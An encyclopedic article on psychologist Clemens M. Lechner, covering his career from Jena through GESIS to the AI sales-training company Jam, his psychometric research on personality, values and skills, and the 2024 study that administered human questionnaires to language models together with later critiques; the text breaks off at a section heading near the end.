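# Clemens M. Lechner: His Career and His Work on Psychometrics and AI

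## Lechner's career, from Jena to GESIS and an AI company

Clemens M. Lechner is a German psychologist who specialises in questionnaires that measure people's skills, personality and values. For years he led the scale development team at GESIS – Leibniz Institute for the Social Sciences, a publicly funded research institute with a site in Mannheim. In 2024 he co-founded Jam, a Munich company that sells AI software for training salespeople.

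Lechner comes up in discussions of AI mainly because of two papers, both with Max Pellert as first author and Lechner as second. In the 2024 paper, the team gave psychological questionnaires written for people to language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to process or produce language. They called this "AI Psychometrics". In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used language models to examine a questionnaire. Most of Lechner's other publications are about measuring people and don't involve AI. The two AI papers use methods and standards of evidence from that older work.

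### The basic terms of psychometrics

Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological characteristics such as skills, personality and values, which nobody can observe directly. *Documenting Measurement Instruments for the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Schmidt and Lechner, 2020), a GESIS guideline for survey researchers, starts by explaining that researchers can only infer these characteristics from people's answers, so their research is no better than the instrument that collects those answers.

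Suppose a researcher measures orderliness by asking people how far they agree, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), with four statements: "I put things back where they belong", "My desk is tidy", "I write a list before I go shopping" and "I often lose my keys". Each statement is an item. An inventory is a questionnaire made up of many items, which may measure one characteristic or several. The item about the keys is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates low orderliness, so the researcher flips the answer before using it, turning a 2 into a 4 or a 5 into a 1. Someone who answers 4, 5, 3 and 2 gets 4, 5, 3 and 4 after the flip, and the average, 4, is that person's scale score for orderliness.

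Reliability is how consistently an inventory measures. If the same person fills in the four items again two weeks later and has not changed in the meantime, the score should again come out near 4. Danner (2016), in *Reliability*, another of the GESIS guidelines, presents five ways of estimating it, of which this repeat measurement is the most intuitive. A cheaper way needs only one sitting and looks at whether the items of a scale go together across many people. The usual figure for that is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items,

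α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

Alpha is 0 when answers to the items are uncorrelated, because the variance of the total score then equals the sum of the item variances. It approaches 1 when people who keep a tidy desk also tend to write lists and hold on to their keys, because the variance of the total is then much larger than that sum.

A high alpha does not show what the items have in common. That is a question of validity, which is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended characteristic. The four items could correlate strongly because some people care about appearing orderly and others don't. To find out, a researcher might compare the scores with flatmates' reports or photographs of desks. Schmidt and Lechner list several kinds of validity evidence, including whether each item's wording matches the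 definition of the characteristic, whether the answers group together as the theory predicts, and whether the scores relate plausibly to things outside the questionnaire.

The GESIS guideline *Validity* (2024) treats validity as an ongoing process of justification, and explicitly not as a fixed property of an instrument. In their checklist, Schmidt and Lechner ask for the target population for which an instrument was developed and validated, with "working-age women" and "immigrant youth" as examples. This matters for the later work on AI because psychologists developed the standard inventories on human respondents, and evidence about humans does not automatically carry over to software that answers the same items.

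### Jena and Warsaw

Lechner started in developmental psychology and later moved into measurement. According to the CV in his doctoral thesis, *The Boon and Bane of Religiosity in Dealing With Uncertainties* (2014), he studied psychology at the University of Jena from October 2005 to July 2011, with a minor in sociology. He earned his diploma, equivalent to a master's degree, with distinction. He spent the winter of 2007–08 as a visiting student at the Warsaw School of Social Sciences and Humanities.

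Lechner's early experience in debating and rhetoric is relevant to the companies that came later. He had worked as a trainer in rhetoric and political communication since 2008, and in June 2011 he won the debating championship of the German-speaking universities. According to a speaker biography from the conference organiser UNLEASH, which is promotional in tone, he also founded Kairos Communication, a business that trained young leaders in persuasive communication.

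Lechner began his doctorate in Jena in September 2011 under Rainer K. Silbereisen, with Martin Tomasik as second supervisor, and passed the oral examination in March 2014. His thesis examined how people cope with the uncertainty that social change brings into their working and family lives, and whether religiosity helps them. It used a survey of 3,078 people aged 16 to 46 in Poland in the spring of 2009. Lechner chose Poland because it was highly religious and changing fast. He was the main author of all three studies in the thesis, with Silbereisen, Tomasik and Jacek Wasilewski, who had led the Polish project, as co-authors.

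The results were mixed. In the first study, uncertainty about work was less strongly associated with depressive symptoms among religious people, but religiosity did not weaken its association with life satisfaction or satisfaction with work. The second study compared districts. Where opportunities were good, people who felt supported by their religion were more likely to keep pursuing their goals at work. Where opportunities were poor, they were more likely to let go of goals they had little chance of reaching. Lechner judged that these were probably the healthier responses in each place. Religious people also reported less uncertainty about family life, but among those who did feel uncertain about it, religiosity was associated with more distress. He suspected that such uncertainty clashes with religious norms about how a family should live.

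Participants answered the survey only once, so these associations cannot establish what caused what. The three studies also measured religiosity differently. The first used attendance and self-identification, the second used perceived support, and the third used self-identification and identification with the religious community. Some of the difference between the results could therefore come from the measures, the kind of problem Lechner later specialised in at GESIS.

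From 2014 to 2016 he held a postdoctoral fellowship in the international Pathways to Adulthood programme, which the Jacobs Foundation funded.

### Team leader at GESIS

In 2016 Lechner joined the department of Survey Design and Methodology at GESIS as a senior researcher, and in 2018 he took over its team for scale development and documentation. According to his GESIS staff page, the team has six postdoctoral researchers and four doctoral candidates. GESIS largely provides services to other social scientists, and much of the team's work is of this kind.

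The main service is ZIS, an open-access repository of items, scales, tests and whole questionnaires. Researchers can use it to find an instrument that others have already tested, or to publish their own in a form that others can cite. On his staff page, Lechner puts the holdings at more than 300 instruments, most of them in German, with a growing number in English. An older count, in GESIS's *Survey Design and Methodology (SDM)*, was just over 200. A sociologist who needs a measure of trust in institutions can take one with known reliability instead of writing new questions, and results from different surveys become easier to compare. Schmidt and Lechner's checklist serves the same purpose by setting out what the developers of an instrument should record: the exact wording, the response categories, how to combine the answers into a score and handle missing ones, the samples they used, and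 the evidence on reliability and validity.

Alongside the repository, the team set up an open-access journal, *Measurement Instruments for the Social Sciences*. According to its *Aims and scope*, authors should support their claims about an instrument with quantitative evidence. BioMed Central published the first issue in December 2019, and the journal later moved to PsychOpen GOLD, the platform of the Leibniz Institute for Psychology.

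The team also advises researchers who are developing or choosing an instrument, and helps them with the statistics. Lechner names measurement invariance testing as one topic. It checks whether an inventory measures the same characteristic in the same way in different groups, such as two countries or language versions. Without this check, a difference between the average scores of Germans and Poles might reflect only how a translator worded an item. The team's work has also been moving towards software. In a job advertisement that closed in April 2025, GESIS announced that ZIS would soon become part of a larger product, with tools for researchers to build their own instruments.

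The largest international project Lechner worked on at GESIS is PIAAC, the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs it to measure how well adults in many countries read, calculate and solve problems. Participants complete test tasks and a background questionnaire on topics such as their education and work. For the OECD's technical report on the 2023 survey, Lechner co-wrote a chapter on how the questionnaire was developed, with Babs Jacobs as first author and eight others, and a chapter on checking the data it produced, with eight co-authors. In 2024 the OECD published a working paper by his GESIS colleague Beatrice Rammstedt, Lechner and Daniel Danner on what non-cognitive skills add to literacy. His own research in these years, on inventories of personality, values and social skills, developed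 alongside this service work and used much of the same data and methods.

### vCoach, Lepaya and Jam

In 2020, two years after he became team leader, Lechner founded vCoach in Munich with Benjamin Gumpp, Stephanie Mayer and Tobias Hölzer, according to the technology news site Silicon Canals. He was the company's chief scientist. Users uploaded videos of themselves giving a presentation, and the software gave them feedback on their delivery without a human trainer. The product was close to his earlier work training speakers and scoring skills. *vCoach GmbH*, a company profile on Munich Startup, lists DHL, Telefónica and Boehringer Ingelheim among the customers and records an HR innovation award in 2020.

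On 12 September 2022 the Dutch training company Lepaya announced that it had bought vCoach. Lepaya, which René Janssen and Peter Kuperus had founded in 2018, taught workplace skills through a mix of online and classroom courses and wanted vCoach's feedback technology for its own platform. Sidorczuk (2022) wrote in the company's announcement, *Dutch edtech scale-up Lepaya acquires AI-based online coaching provider vCoach*, that Hölzer would become head of AI. Lechner became research and development lead, according to the company page of Jam. Lepaya's own author page lists him as "AI evangelist".

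Hölzer and Lechner started again in 2024, founding Jam with Sebastian Klein, who had earlier sold a food company to Delivery Hero. Klein is chief executive, Hölzer chief technology officer and Lechner chief product officer. Jam says it has more than ten employees and more than 500 active users, and lists 10xFounders, First Momentum and Picus Capital as investors. It also credits Lechner on its company page with over a hundred publications on "skill assessments". That description is generous. His publication list at GESIS has about fifty journal articles from 2016 to 2025, on subjects ranging from job loss among immigrants to the adoption of cryptocurrency, though the list is incomplete and omits the 2024 paper on language models.

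Jam sells practice and assessment for sales staff. An employee or job candidate holds a spoken sales conversation with an AI that plays the customer, and the software scores the performance and suggests improvements. The product also scores recordings of real calls and helps managers build training programmes. Jam illustrates the hiring tool with an invented candidate who receives a total of 78 points and the verdict "Strong hire". The candidate scores 88 for questions about the customer's situation, 74 for discovering the problem, 62 for exploring its implications and 68 for presenting the benefit of a solution.

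In psychometric terms the total is a scale score, so the criteria from Lechner's guideline apply to it. Applying them means asking how the software combines the four parts, whether the same candidate would get a similar result next week against an AI customer that behaves differently, and whether people with high scores go on to sell more. The plain average of the four parts would be 73, so if the illustration matches the real product, the software must weight them or add another component. Jam advertises 41 per cent "skill growth" and a 26 per cent increase in revenue, but gives no sample, comparison group or measure alongside these figures, so nobody could use them to judge the reliability or validity of the scores.

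In November 2026, Lechner's statement on the site read, "AI alone doesn't improve performance – people empowered by AI do." He added that the platform rests on the best available science about how to help humans perform at their best. This is a sales message, though it fits a product that scores people and is meant to help them improve. In his academic papers on AI, language models are instead assessed themselves or used to study questionnaires.

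It is unclear whether Lechner still holds a post at GESIS. A March 2026 copy of his staff page lists him as team leader from 2018 to the present, but the September 2025 paper by Pellert and colleagues gives his only affiliation as Jam Technologies GmbH, the name Jam uses in its privacy policy. The omission of GESIS is probably not a formatting error, because the paper lists GESIS as a second affiliation for Markus Strohmaier. Staff pages often go out of date, so Lechner had probably moved to Jam by the autumn of 2025, though neither his GESIS page nor Jam's site gives a departure date. He has kept working with people at the institute. Another GESIS staff page lists an article on personality and cognitive ability by Rammstedt, Vera Vogel, Matthias Roth and Lechner as forthcoming in 2026.

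## How Lechner measured personality, values and skills in people

Most of Lechner's measurement research deals with problems that arise between a person's answer and the number a researcher analyses. Surveys have room for only a few items per characteristic, some people agree with whatever they read, and every score contains random error. He did much of this work with Beatrice Rammstedt of GESIS, who has also led a unit for psychological assessment and survey methodology at the University of Mannheim since 2011. In 2015, the year before he joined GESIS, they published a paper on cognitive ability and the tendency to agree with questionnaire statements among older adults. MADOC, the university's publication repository, lists 21 of their joint works up to 2024, but the list is incomplete.

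### The Big Five in a few items

Psychologists most often describe personality using the Big Five dimensions: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and persistence), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). A person gets a score on each dimension rather than being assigned to a type. One current inventory, the BFI-2, has 60 items, 12 for each dimension, and splits every dimension into three narrower facets. Extraversion, for example, covers sociability, assertiveness and energy level.

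Sixty items are too many for a survey that is mainly about jobs or health. In 2007 Rammstedt and Oliver John cut an older 44-item inventory to ten items, two per dimension. Answering them takes about one minute, according to *A Short Scale for Assessing the Big Five Dimensions of Personality*. Many surveys have since adopted the Big Five. In *The Big Five Personality Dimensions in Large-Scale Surveys* (2023), Rammstedt, Roemer and colleagues counted 25 public data sets in Germany that cover all five dimensions, each with a random sample of about 1,500 people or more.

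Shortening a scale normally costs reliability. Lechner, Bhaktha and colleagues, in *Why ability point estimates can be pointless*, a 2021 primer for survey researchers, give the standard formula for the effect of changing a test's length by a factor *k*:

new reliability = *k* × old reliability / [1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability].

If a 12-item scale has a reliability of .85, the formula predicts about .74 for six items, .59 for three and .49 for two. Random error also weakens correlations, multiplying them by the square root of the reliability. If extraversion truly correlates at .30 with an outcome that the survey measures perfectly, the 12-item scale would show a correlation of about .28 and the three-item scale about .23. A researcher with thousands of respondents can often accept that loss, but a psychologist advising one person cannot rely on a score with a reliability of .59.

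Rammstedt, Lechner and Danner (2021) compared three short or extra-short Big Five forms and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Short forms do not fall short*. In pilot studies for PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, participants answered all 60 items of the BFI-2, and the researchers compared the full inventory with its 30-item and 15-item versions. Rammstedt, Lechner and Danner reported in 2024 that all three accounted for differences in many outcomes about equally well. The OECD chose the 15-item version for its main survey, and 28 of the 31 participating countries used it.

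The formula treats items as interchangeable, which may explain part of this good result. The 15-item version takes one item from each facet, so it keeps the breadth of the dimension. But it loses detail, because one item cannot measure assertiveness well enough to separate it from sociability. The pilots also leave some doubt about how people answer the 15 items without the other 45.

### People who agree with everything

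Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Suppose someone ticks 4 out of 5 for both "is outgoing" and "is quiet". The second item is reverse-keyed, so the researcher turns the 4 into a 2 (6 − 4 = 2) and averages the two items to get an extraversion score of 3, the middle of the scale. If all the items were like "is outgoing", the same person would have scored 4 and looked fairly extraverted.

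The 3 is better than the 4 but still ambiguous, because it could come from a moderately outgoing person or from someone who paid little attention to the content. To tell these apart, researchers can average the raw (unflipped) answers to an equal number of positive and reverse-keyed items, then subtract the scale's midpoint. Here that gives 4 − 3 = 1, a sign of acquiescence. A consistent extravert who answers 5 and 1 has a raw average of 3, and so an acquiescence score of 0. The index is very rough with only two items, so researchers normally calculate it across a whole inventory.

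Very short scales are especially prone to this problem because three items cannot be split evenly between positive and reverse-keyed ones. If two are positive and one is reverse-keyed, a person who adds one point to every answer gains a third of a point on the final score. Acquiescence can also distort the correlations between items. "Outgoing" and "quiet" should correlate negatively, but if many respondents agree with both, the negative correlation shrinks and the two items may no longer appear to measure opposite ends of one dimension.

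In 2019 Lechner, Melanie Partsch, Danner and Rammstedt proposed a common framework for the individual, situational and cultural correlates of acquiescence. The cultural correlates matter most for international surveys. In *Acquiescence response styles* (2017), Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak analysed representative data from almost 40,000 people in 20 European countries. They attributed 15 per cent of the variance in acquiescence to differences between countries in corruption and collectivism. Within countries, education and conservatism explained part of the differences between people.

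Because of these associations, acquiescence adds more than random noise to scores. If people with less education agree more often, a scale with only positive items can give them higher scores on almost anything it measures. A larger sample will not remove this error, because the error runs in the same direction for the whole group.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. His theory originally distinguished ten values and arranged them in a circle. The same action can often serve two neighbouring values, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, someone who gives up a well-paid job to care for a relative puts benevolence ahead of achievement. Schwartz also grouped the ten into four higher-order values, which form two pairs of opposites.

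| Higher-order value | Values it covers | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |

Hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. In 2012, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the circle into 19 narrower values in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. Two of the co-authors, Constanze Beierlein, then at GESIS, and Eldad Davidov, later worked with Lechner on a much shorter values inventory.

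Values questionnaires usually describe a person and ask how similar the respondent is. In the version that ZIS documents, answers run from 1, "very much like me", to 6, "not like me at all", and researchers flip them so that a higher score means a more important value. The questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items to offset acquiescence, so a respondent who says "like me" to nearly everything gets high scores for both power and universalism. Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average across all items from their score for each value, which leaves the priority of each value relative to the others.

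In *Measuring the Four Higher-Order Values in Schwartz's Theory* (2024), Lechner, Beierlein, Davidov and Schwartz tested a 17-item inventory of the four higher-order values. They used the GESIS Panel, a survey that repeatedly questions the same randomly selected participants and has included these items every year since 2013.

One test used multidimensional scaling, which maps each item as a point and places items closer together the more strongly their answers correlate. The 17 items formed the expected regions around a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides, as they should if Schwartz is right. Each of the four scales also measured a single dimension, and the scores correlated with personality and well-being in plausible ways.

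Scores one year apart correlated at .65 to .69, so people largely kept their rank order. Some people's values may have changed, and some of the movement must be measurement error. If a scale's reliability were .75, for instance, a correlation of .67 would correspond to a stability of about .89 in the values themselves. The inventory is better suited to following large groups than to detecting a change in one person's values since last year.

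### Skills and traits

A personality trait describes what someone typically does, while a skill, as Lechner and his co-authors use the term, is what someone can do when the situation calls for it. For example, a quiet engineer may avoid leading meetings but still run one well when the manager is ill. This engineer would score low on extraversion and high on leadership skill.

The Behavioral, Emotional, and Social Skills Inventory (BESSI), which Christopher Soto and colleagues developed in English, reflects this distinction by having people rate how well they can do things such as "Lead a group of people" or "Calm down when I'm feeling anxious". According to *Social, Emotional, and Behavioral Skills*, a study of adolescents that used the inventory, ratings range from 1, "not at all well", to 5, "exceptionally well". The inventory's 192 items measure 32 skills in about 15 minutes. Most of the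 skills belong to one of five domains, each with a counterpart in the Big Five. For example, self-management corresponds to conscientiousness, and social engagement to extraversion.

*The Behavioral, Emotional, and Social Skills Inventory (BESSI)* (Lechner, Knopf et al., 2022) presents a German version of the inventory, which Lechner produced and tested with colleagues including Rammstedt and Soto. Two translators worked independently, a review group compared their versions, and an adjudicator settled the remaining disagreements. In January 2021 the team tested the translation on 1,134 people aged 14 to 64. To save time, they randomly assigned each person a combination of four of the six items for each skill.

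Self-reflection turned out to measure two dimensions instead of one. Other scales had a smaller problem, in which two items correlated more strongly than their common skill could explain. Often the wording was responsible. "Learn about other cultures" and "Study other languages or cultures" share a word as well as a topic, so people answer them alike for both reasons. The team replaced 14 items and tested the new version on 940 adults. All 32 scales now measured one dimension each, and their average reliability rose from .85 to .90. (This was McDonald's omega, a relative of Cronbach's alpha that allows some items to reflect the skill more strongly than others.)

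A subset of 203 people had answered the revised version about eight months earlier. Their scores at the two times correlated at .66 on average, or .79 after the researchers corrected for measurement error. People's rankings on these skills were therefore fairly stable.

Lechner and his co-authors tested whether the inventory measured anything beyond personality by comparing it with a 30-item Big Five inventory that 767 participants had also answered. Each skill domain correlated most strongly with its Big Five counterpart. These correlations averaged .58 and reached at most .68, which is a large overlap but well short of a complete one. Among the 607 people with intelligence scores, the 32 skills' correlations with intelligence were mostly near zero, and none exceeded .20.

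Lechner and colleagues read the weak link with intelligence as support for the idea that people can develop many of these skills independently of cognitive ability. They also suggest that the link may be weak because people don't know how skilled they are. Even for cognitive abilities, self-ratings and test results often correlate at only about .30. Respondents placed themselves above the midpoint on 31 of the 32 skills, and all the skills correlated positively with one another. A general habit of rating oneself favourably could produce some of that pattern. Asking "how well can you do this?" separates skills from traits more clearly than older questionnaires did, but people are still giving their opinion of their own skill. Ratings by colleagues or performance in real tasks would be better evidence that the engineer can lead a meeting.

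### Why one score per person can mislead

Every scale score is an estimate. If scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a reliability of .75, the typical error for one person is 0.8 × √(1 − .75) = 0.4 points. Someone who scores 3.5 could easily have a true level of 3 or 4. A data file usually contains only the 3.5, which researchers then analyse as if it were exact.

In their 2021 primer, Lechner and colleagues explain why this is a problem in large skill surveys such as PIAAC. These surveys aim to describe populations, so each participant may work on only some of the tasks. This design estimates a country's distribution of skills efficiently, but each individual's skill only roughly. Random errors cancel out in a country's average but not in variances or correlations, so a skill usually appears less closely related to earnings or health than it is.

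The error can also make an irrelevant factor look important. Suppose that a skill correlates at .50 with income, and that education correlates at .50 with the skill but affects income only through it. With perfect measurements, a regression would give the skill a weight of .50 and education a weight of zero. If the reliability of the skill score is .64, the skill's weight falls to about .36 and education's rises to about .11. Education's weight now includes part of the skill's effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that education affects income directly. Bhaktha and Lechner (2021), in *To Score or Not to Score?*, studied this problem for personality and socio-emotional skill scales in simulations, where they could compare the estimates with the true values.

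The primer compares ordinary scores with two alternatives. The first, structural equation modelling, estimates the skill and its relations to other variables together, and separates the variance the items share from their errors. It needs answers to individual items and a correct model, and analysts who build different models can get different results from the same data. The second uses plausible values, which are several random draws for each person from the range of skill levels that fit that person's answers and background. The researcher runs the analysis once with each set of draws and combines the results, so the results reflect the uncertainty about each person's skill. Lechner and his co-authors favour plausible values for most research on large surveys, but concede that ordinary scores are much easier to use.

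His own team sometimes used ordinary scores too. It used plain averages to correlate BESSI with the Big Five, and thought the short personality inventory had probably made the correlations weaker than in Soto's original study. If the two measures had reliabilities of .95 and .75, correcting for unreliability would raise the average correlation from .58 to about .69. Skills and traits would then overlap more than the published figure suggests, but still differ.

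### What a comparison between groups requires

Using BESSI to claim that Germans have better self-management skills than Americans would require reliable scores and evidence that those scores reflect skill. The German scores are reliable, and their correlation with conscientiousness is some evidence that they reflect skill. But self-ratings could also differ between countries because of differences in modesty or in how freely people choose the top answer.

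The claim would also need measurement invariance between the two groups, which researchers test in steps. Configural invariance means that the same items belong together in each group. Metric invariance also requires each item to reflect the characteristic equally strongly in both groups, which allows researchers to compare the characteristic's correlations with other variables. Scalar invariance also requires people with the same level of the characteristic to give the same average answer to each item, whichever group they belong to. Researchers need scalar invariance to compare the groups' averages.

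The last step is hard in international values research. *Schwartz value orientations in China, Russia and Germany* (Heim, 2016) describes earlier tests of a Schwartz questionnaire with European survey data. In one round, researchers first had to exclude 11 of 25 countries because some values correlated too highly to separate. The remaining 14 met the metric standard but not the scalar one, so comparing their average values was not justified.

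For BESSI, Lechner and his co-authors found that the skills grouped into domains in nearly the same way in German and English, with similarity coefficients of .93 to .94, where 1 is a perfect match. This supports using the same five domains in both languages. The claim about Germans and Americans would still need a test of scalar invariance, because the finding doesn't show that a score of 4 reflects the same level of skill in both countries.

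## The 2024 study that gave questionnaires to language models

Max Pellert, Lechner, Claudia Wagner, Beatrice Rammstedt and Markus Strohmaier gave inventories of personality, values and beliefs to language models, which differ from human respondents far more than Germans differ from Americans. Their paper, *AI Psychometrics*, appeared in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* in January 2024.

### How the team came together

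Lechner had already published with Strohmaier, a data scientist. Both co-authored *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (Posch, Bleier and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an inventory of the reasons people do small paid tasks online. The team tested the inventory's measurement invariance and found its scores comparable across ten countries. For a related survey, *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (Posch, Bleier and colleagues, 2018), the researchers collected 11,946 usable responses, also in ten countries, after discarding the roughly one-third that failed attention checks. Lechner and Strohmaier both co-authored the 2022 version.

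They also worked together on a study that measured behaviour directly. In *Combining Sensors and Surveys to Study Social Interactions* (2023), Génois, Zens and colleagues presented data from four conferences that GESIS organised in Cologne between 2016 and 2019. Participants filled in a Big Five questionnaire and wore name tags with sensors that registered when two people stood face to face within about 1.5 metres. Researchers could therefore check whether participants who scored high on extraversion met more people.

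According to his University of Mannheim profile, Pellert became an assistant professor at Strohmaier's chair there in 2022, after a doctorate in Vienna on the digital traces of emotional behaviour. The 2024 study drew on a German version of the Big Five Inventory that Rammstedt had published in 1997 for its German-language tests. Strohmaier also worked at GESIS, where Wagner co-headed the department for computational social science.

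### Why a language model might have a psychological profile

Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, much of which expresses people's values, beliefs and personalities. Pellert and colleagues argue that models inevitably pick up psychological traits from this text, "metaphorically speaking", and that these traits can influence what the models produce. If a company uses a model to screen job applications, for example, a bias absorbed from the text could affect applicants. Earlier researchers had looked for such biases with questions they made up themselves, such as whether one should kill people. Psychometric questionnaires are more systematic, and psychologists have already tested them on humans.

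The idea of giving psychological tests to machines is much older, but the early work was about intelligence tests. In 1964 Thomas Evans described a program that solved geometric analogies from an intelligence test, and in 1973 Allen Newell suggested building a single program that could take an entire test. By 2003 other researchers were using "psychometric AI" to mean the attempt to build systems that do well on every established test of mental ability. Pellert and his co-authors extended the field to characteristics whose tests have no right answers, and called it "AI psychometrics".

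Training text plausibly leaves traces in a model, since earlier studies had found gender and racial biases in language models. The argument also requires that questionnaire scores reflect these traces, and that the traces affect what the model does elsewhere. The 2024 study did not test either assumption directly.

### From an item to a score

The team used zero-shot classification, in which a model scores how well each of several labels fits a text, without having been trained on that task. The technique uses models trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is asleep on the sofa" implies "A man is resting", but not "A man is cooking". Such a model can also score how well each possible response fits a questionnaire item.

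The researchers presented one item at a time with its response options and recorded the probability the model assigned to each option. The Big Five Inventory, for example, asks respondents whether they see themselves as someone who "is talkative". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Response | Value | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree strongly | 1 | .05 |
| Disagree a little | 2 | .10 |
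| Neither agree nor disagree | 3 | .20 |
| Agree a little | 4 | .40 |
| Agree strongly | 5 | .25 |

A researcher can turn such a distribution into one number by taking the most probable option, which gives 4, or by weighting each value by its probability, which gives 3.7. The inventory's usual scoring rules then apply. If the reverse-keyed item "is reserved" came out at 2.5, the researcher would flip it to 3.5 and average it with the first item's 3.7 to get 3.6. This example uses two items, but the real extraversion scale has eight.

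Nobody had told the models that the options were ordered, yet the probabilities usually did not concentrate at both ends of the scale. Pellert and his co-authors took this as a first sign of consistency. This is weak evidence because a sensible distribution for one item doesn't show that the model would respond similarly to another item about the same trait.

It's also unclear what the probabilities mean. A person who ticks "agree" is accepting the item as a self-description, whereas the model scores how well a response fits a statement. It might score "agree" higher simply because the word fits the item's wording.

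The six English-language models were small by current standards and mostly belonged to the family of BERT, which Google introduced in 2018. Models of this kind analyse text and do not hold conversations. The team left out ChatGPT, GPT-3 and GPT-4 because their outputs vary from one run to the next and depend on the order of examples in the prompt. The researchers also had no local copy of these models, and the provider could change or filter the outputs without telling anyone. With open models, other researchers could repeat the analysis for free on exactly the same software, but the study did not cover the chat models that most people use.

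### Results by inventory

The English-language models had surprisingly similar Big Five scores, all fairly high on agreeableness and extraversion and low on neuroticism. DistilRoBERTa scored higher than the others on openness, and DistilBART scored lower on conscientiousness. The three models tested in German differed more from one another, and scores for the same model also differed between languages. XLM-RoBERTa, for instance, scored higher on agreeableness in English than in German. Pellert and his co-authors point out that such a difference could come from the translation of the items or from the training text in each language. Researchers use measurement invariance tests to address this problem in humans.

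The team also used a 28-item inventory of four darker traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Most models scored between 2 and 3 on a five-point scale, which is within the normal human range. DistilRoBERTa and BART scored high on narcissism.

The researchers measured the Schwartz values with the 57-item PVQ-RR. Most models scored low on most of the ten values, and multilingual DeBERTa hardly distinguished between the values. Because the theory is about priorities, a person can't easily rank every value as unimportant, so uniformly low scores may reflect a tendency toward the lower end of the response scale. DistilRoBERTa had a more distinct profile, with higher scores for hedonism, stimulation and, to some extent, benevolence.

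The PVQ-RR has a male and a female version that differ only in their pronouns, so any difference between a model's scores on the two must come from the pronouns. Pellert and colleagues found some signs of gender bias but described most of the differences as small. The largest difference was in DeBERTa, which scored higher on achievement with male pronouns.

The University of Mannheim's press release, *Study Shows that Language-Based AI Models Have Hidden Morals and Values* (2024), gives a stronger impression than the paper. It says that achievement stood out when the text was about a man, while "security" and "tradition" dominated for women. The paper's discussion of the results mentions the achievement gap in one model and doesn't mention any pattern for security or tradition. The release limits the finding to "some models" but leaves out that most differences were small.

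Pellert said in the release that psychometric tests "can be transferred to AI models". Lechner made a narrower claim. He compared the method to measuring people's traits and values, and said that "we can have LLMs [large language models] answer questionnaires and compare their answers". The study supports Lechner's claim, since the models returned answers and the researchers compared them. Transferring a test would also require evidence that the scores mean the same thing for models as for people.

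On a questionnaire about moral norms, the models tended to put more weight than politically moderate Americans do on authority, group loyalty and purity, which conservatives usually stress more. Researchers who gave moral and political questionnaires to later models have instead reported liberal-leaning profiles. Companies train chat models further to be helpful and harmless, which may explain the change, but the questioning methods also differ.

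The last inventory covered beliefs about gender. All the models gave answers emphasising that people of the same sex or gender are alike, and they tended to disagree with items such as "Nonbinary gender identities are valid". These response patterns could matter if a company used one of the models to moderate posts, but the team did not test the models on such a task.

### Whether the scores measure traits

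Pellert and his co-authors presented their study as a demonstration. They wrote that several of their assumptions were untested, called for more research on reliability and validity, and warned against treating "mere prediction machines" as human. Other researchers have since tested many of these assumptions, mostly on chat models.

Small changes in how researchers ask the questions can alter a model's scores. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that tests of sexism, racism and morality had low reliability when the answer options were reversed. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites work by Tosato and colleagues in which personality scores also depended on paraphrasing, the order of the items and the earlier conversation. However, *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* (2026), by Mercer, Martin and Swatton, describes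 an earlier study in which GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro answered consistently across many question formats.

Mercer and her co-authors tested whether a language model's answers group together as people's do. They had GPT-4 play 310 invented characters, each of whom rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. When the researchers sorted the adjectives into six dimensions, as in the original human study, three dimensions had a Cronbach's alpha above .90. The other three had a negative alpha, meaning that their adjectives did not form a consistent scale. The structure of the answers only partly resembled that of human personality.

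Consistent answers can also come from a preference for one end of the scale, much like acquiescence in people. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), Meyer, Garcia and Wulff separated this bias from the trait in 56 models. They modelled a respondent's average raw answers as

positive items = *θ* + *b*

reverse-keyed items = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

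where *θ* is the trait, *b* the bias and *m* the midpoint of the scale. The bias works out in the same way as the acquiescence score for people. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4.2 on positive extraversion items and 3.6 on reverse-keyed ones has a bias of 0.9 and a trait estimate of only 3.3, though the positive items alone would make it look very extraverted.

The same equations can be used to test a whole group, by correlating respondents' averages on positive items with their averages on reverse-keyed ones. The correlation should be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, since those who score high on positive items should score low on reverse-keyed ones, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. For the Big Five, the correlations ranged from −.69 to −.82 among 20,993 people and from +.61 to +.81 among the models. Meyer and her co-authors attribute 81 to 90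 per cent of the variation between models to bias, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. Proprietary models, the most capable in the study, were less biased than open ones but still biased.

This is a serious problem for comparing models, because most of the apparent differences between their profiles would not be differences in personality. Models may still have tendencies. Developers train many chat models towards a similar style, so the models may differ too little in these traits for a human inventory to tell them apart.

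Meyer and colleagues did not test BERT-type classifiers, so their percentages do not apply directly to the 2024 study. But the low scores on nearly every value fit the same explanation, and the PVQ-RR has no reverse-keyed items that could rule it out. The Big Five Inventory does have such items, and because Pellert and his co-authors published their data, other researchers could use them to calculate how much of each model's personality profile is bias.

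### Whether the scores predict behaviour

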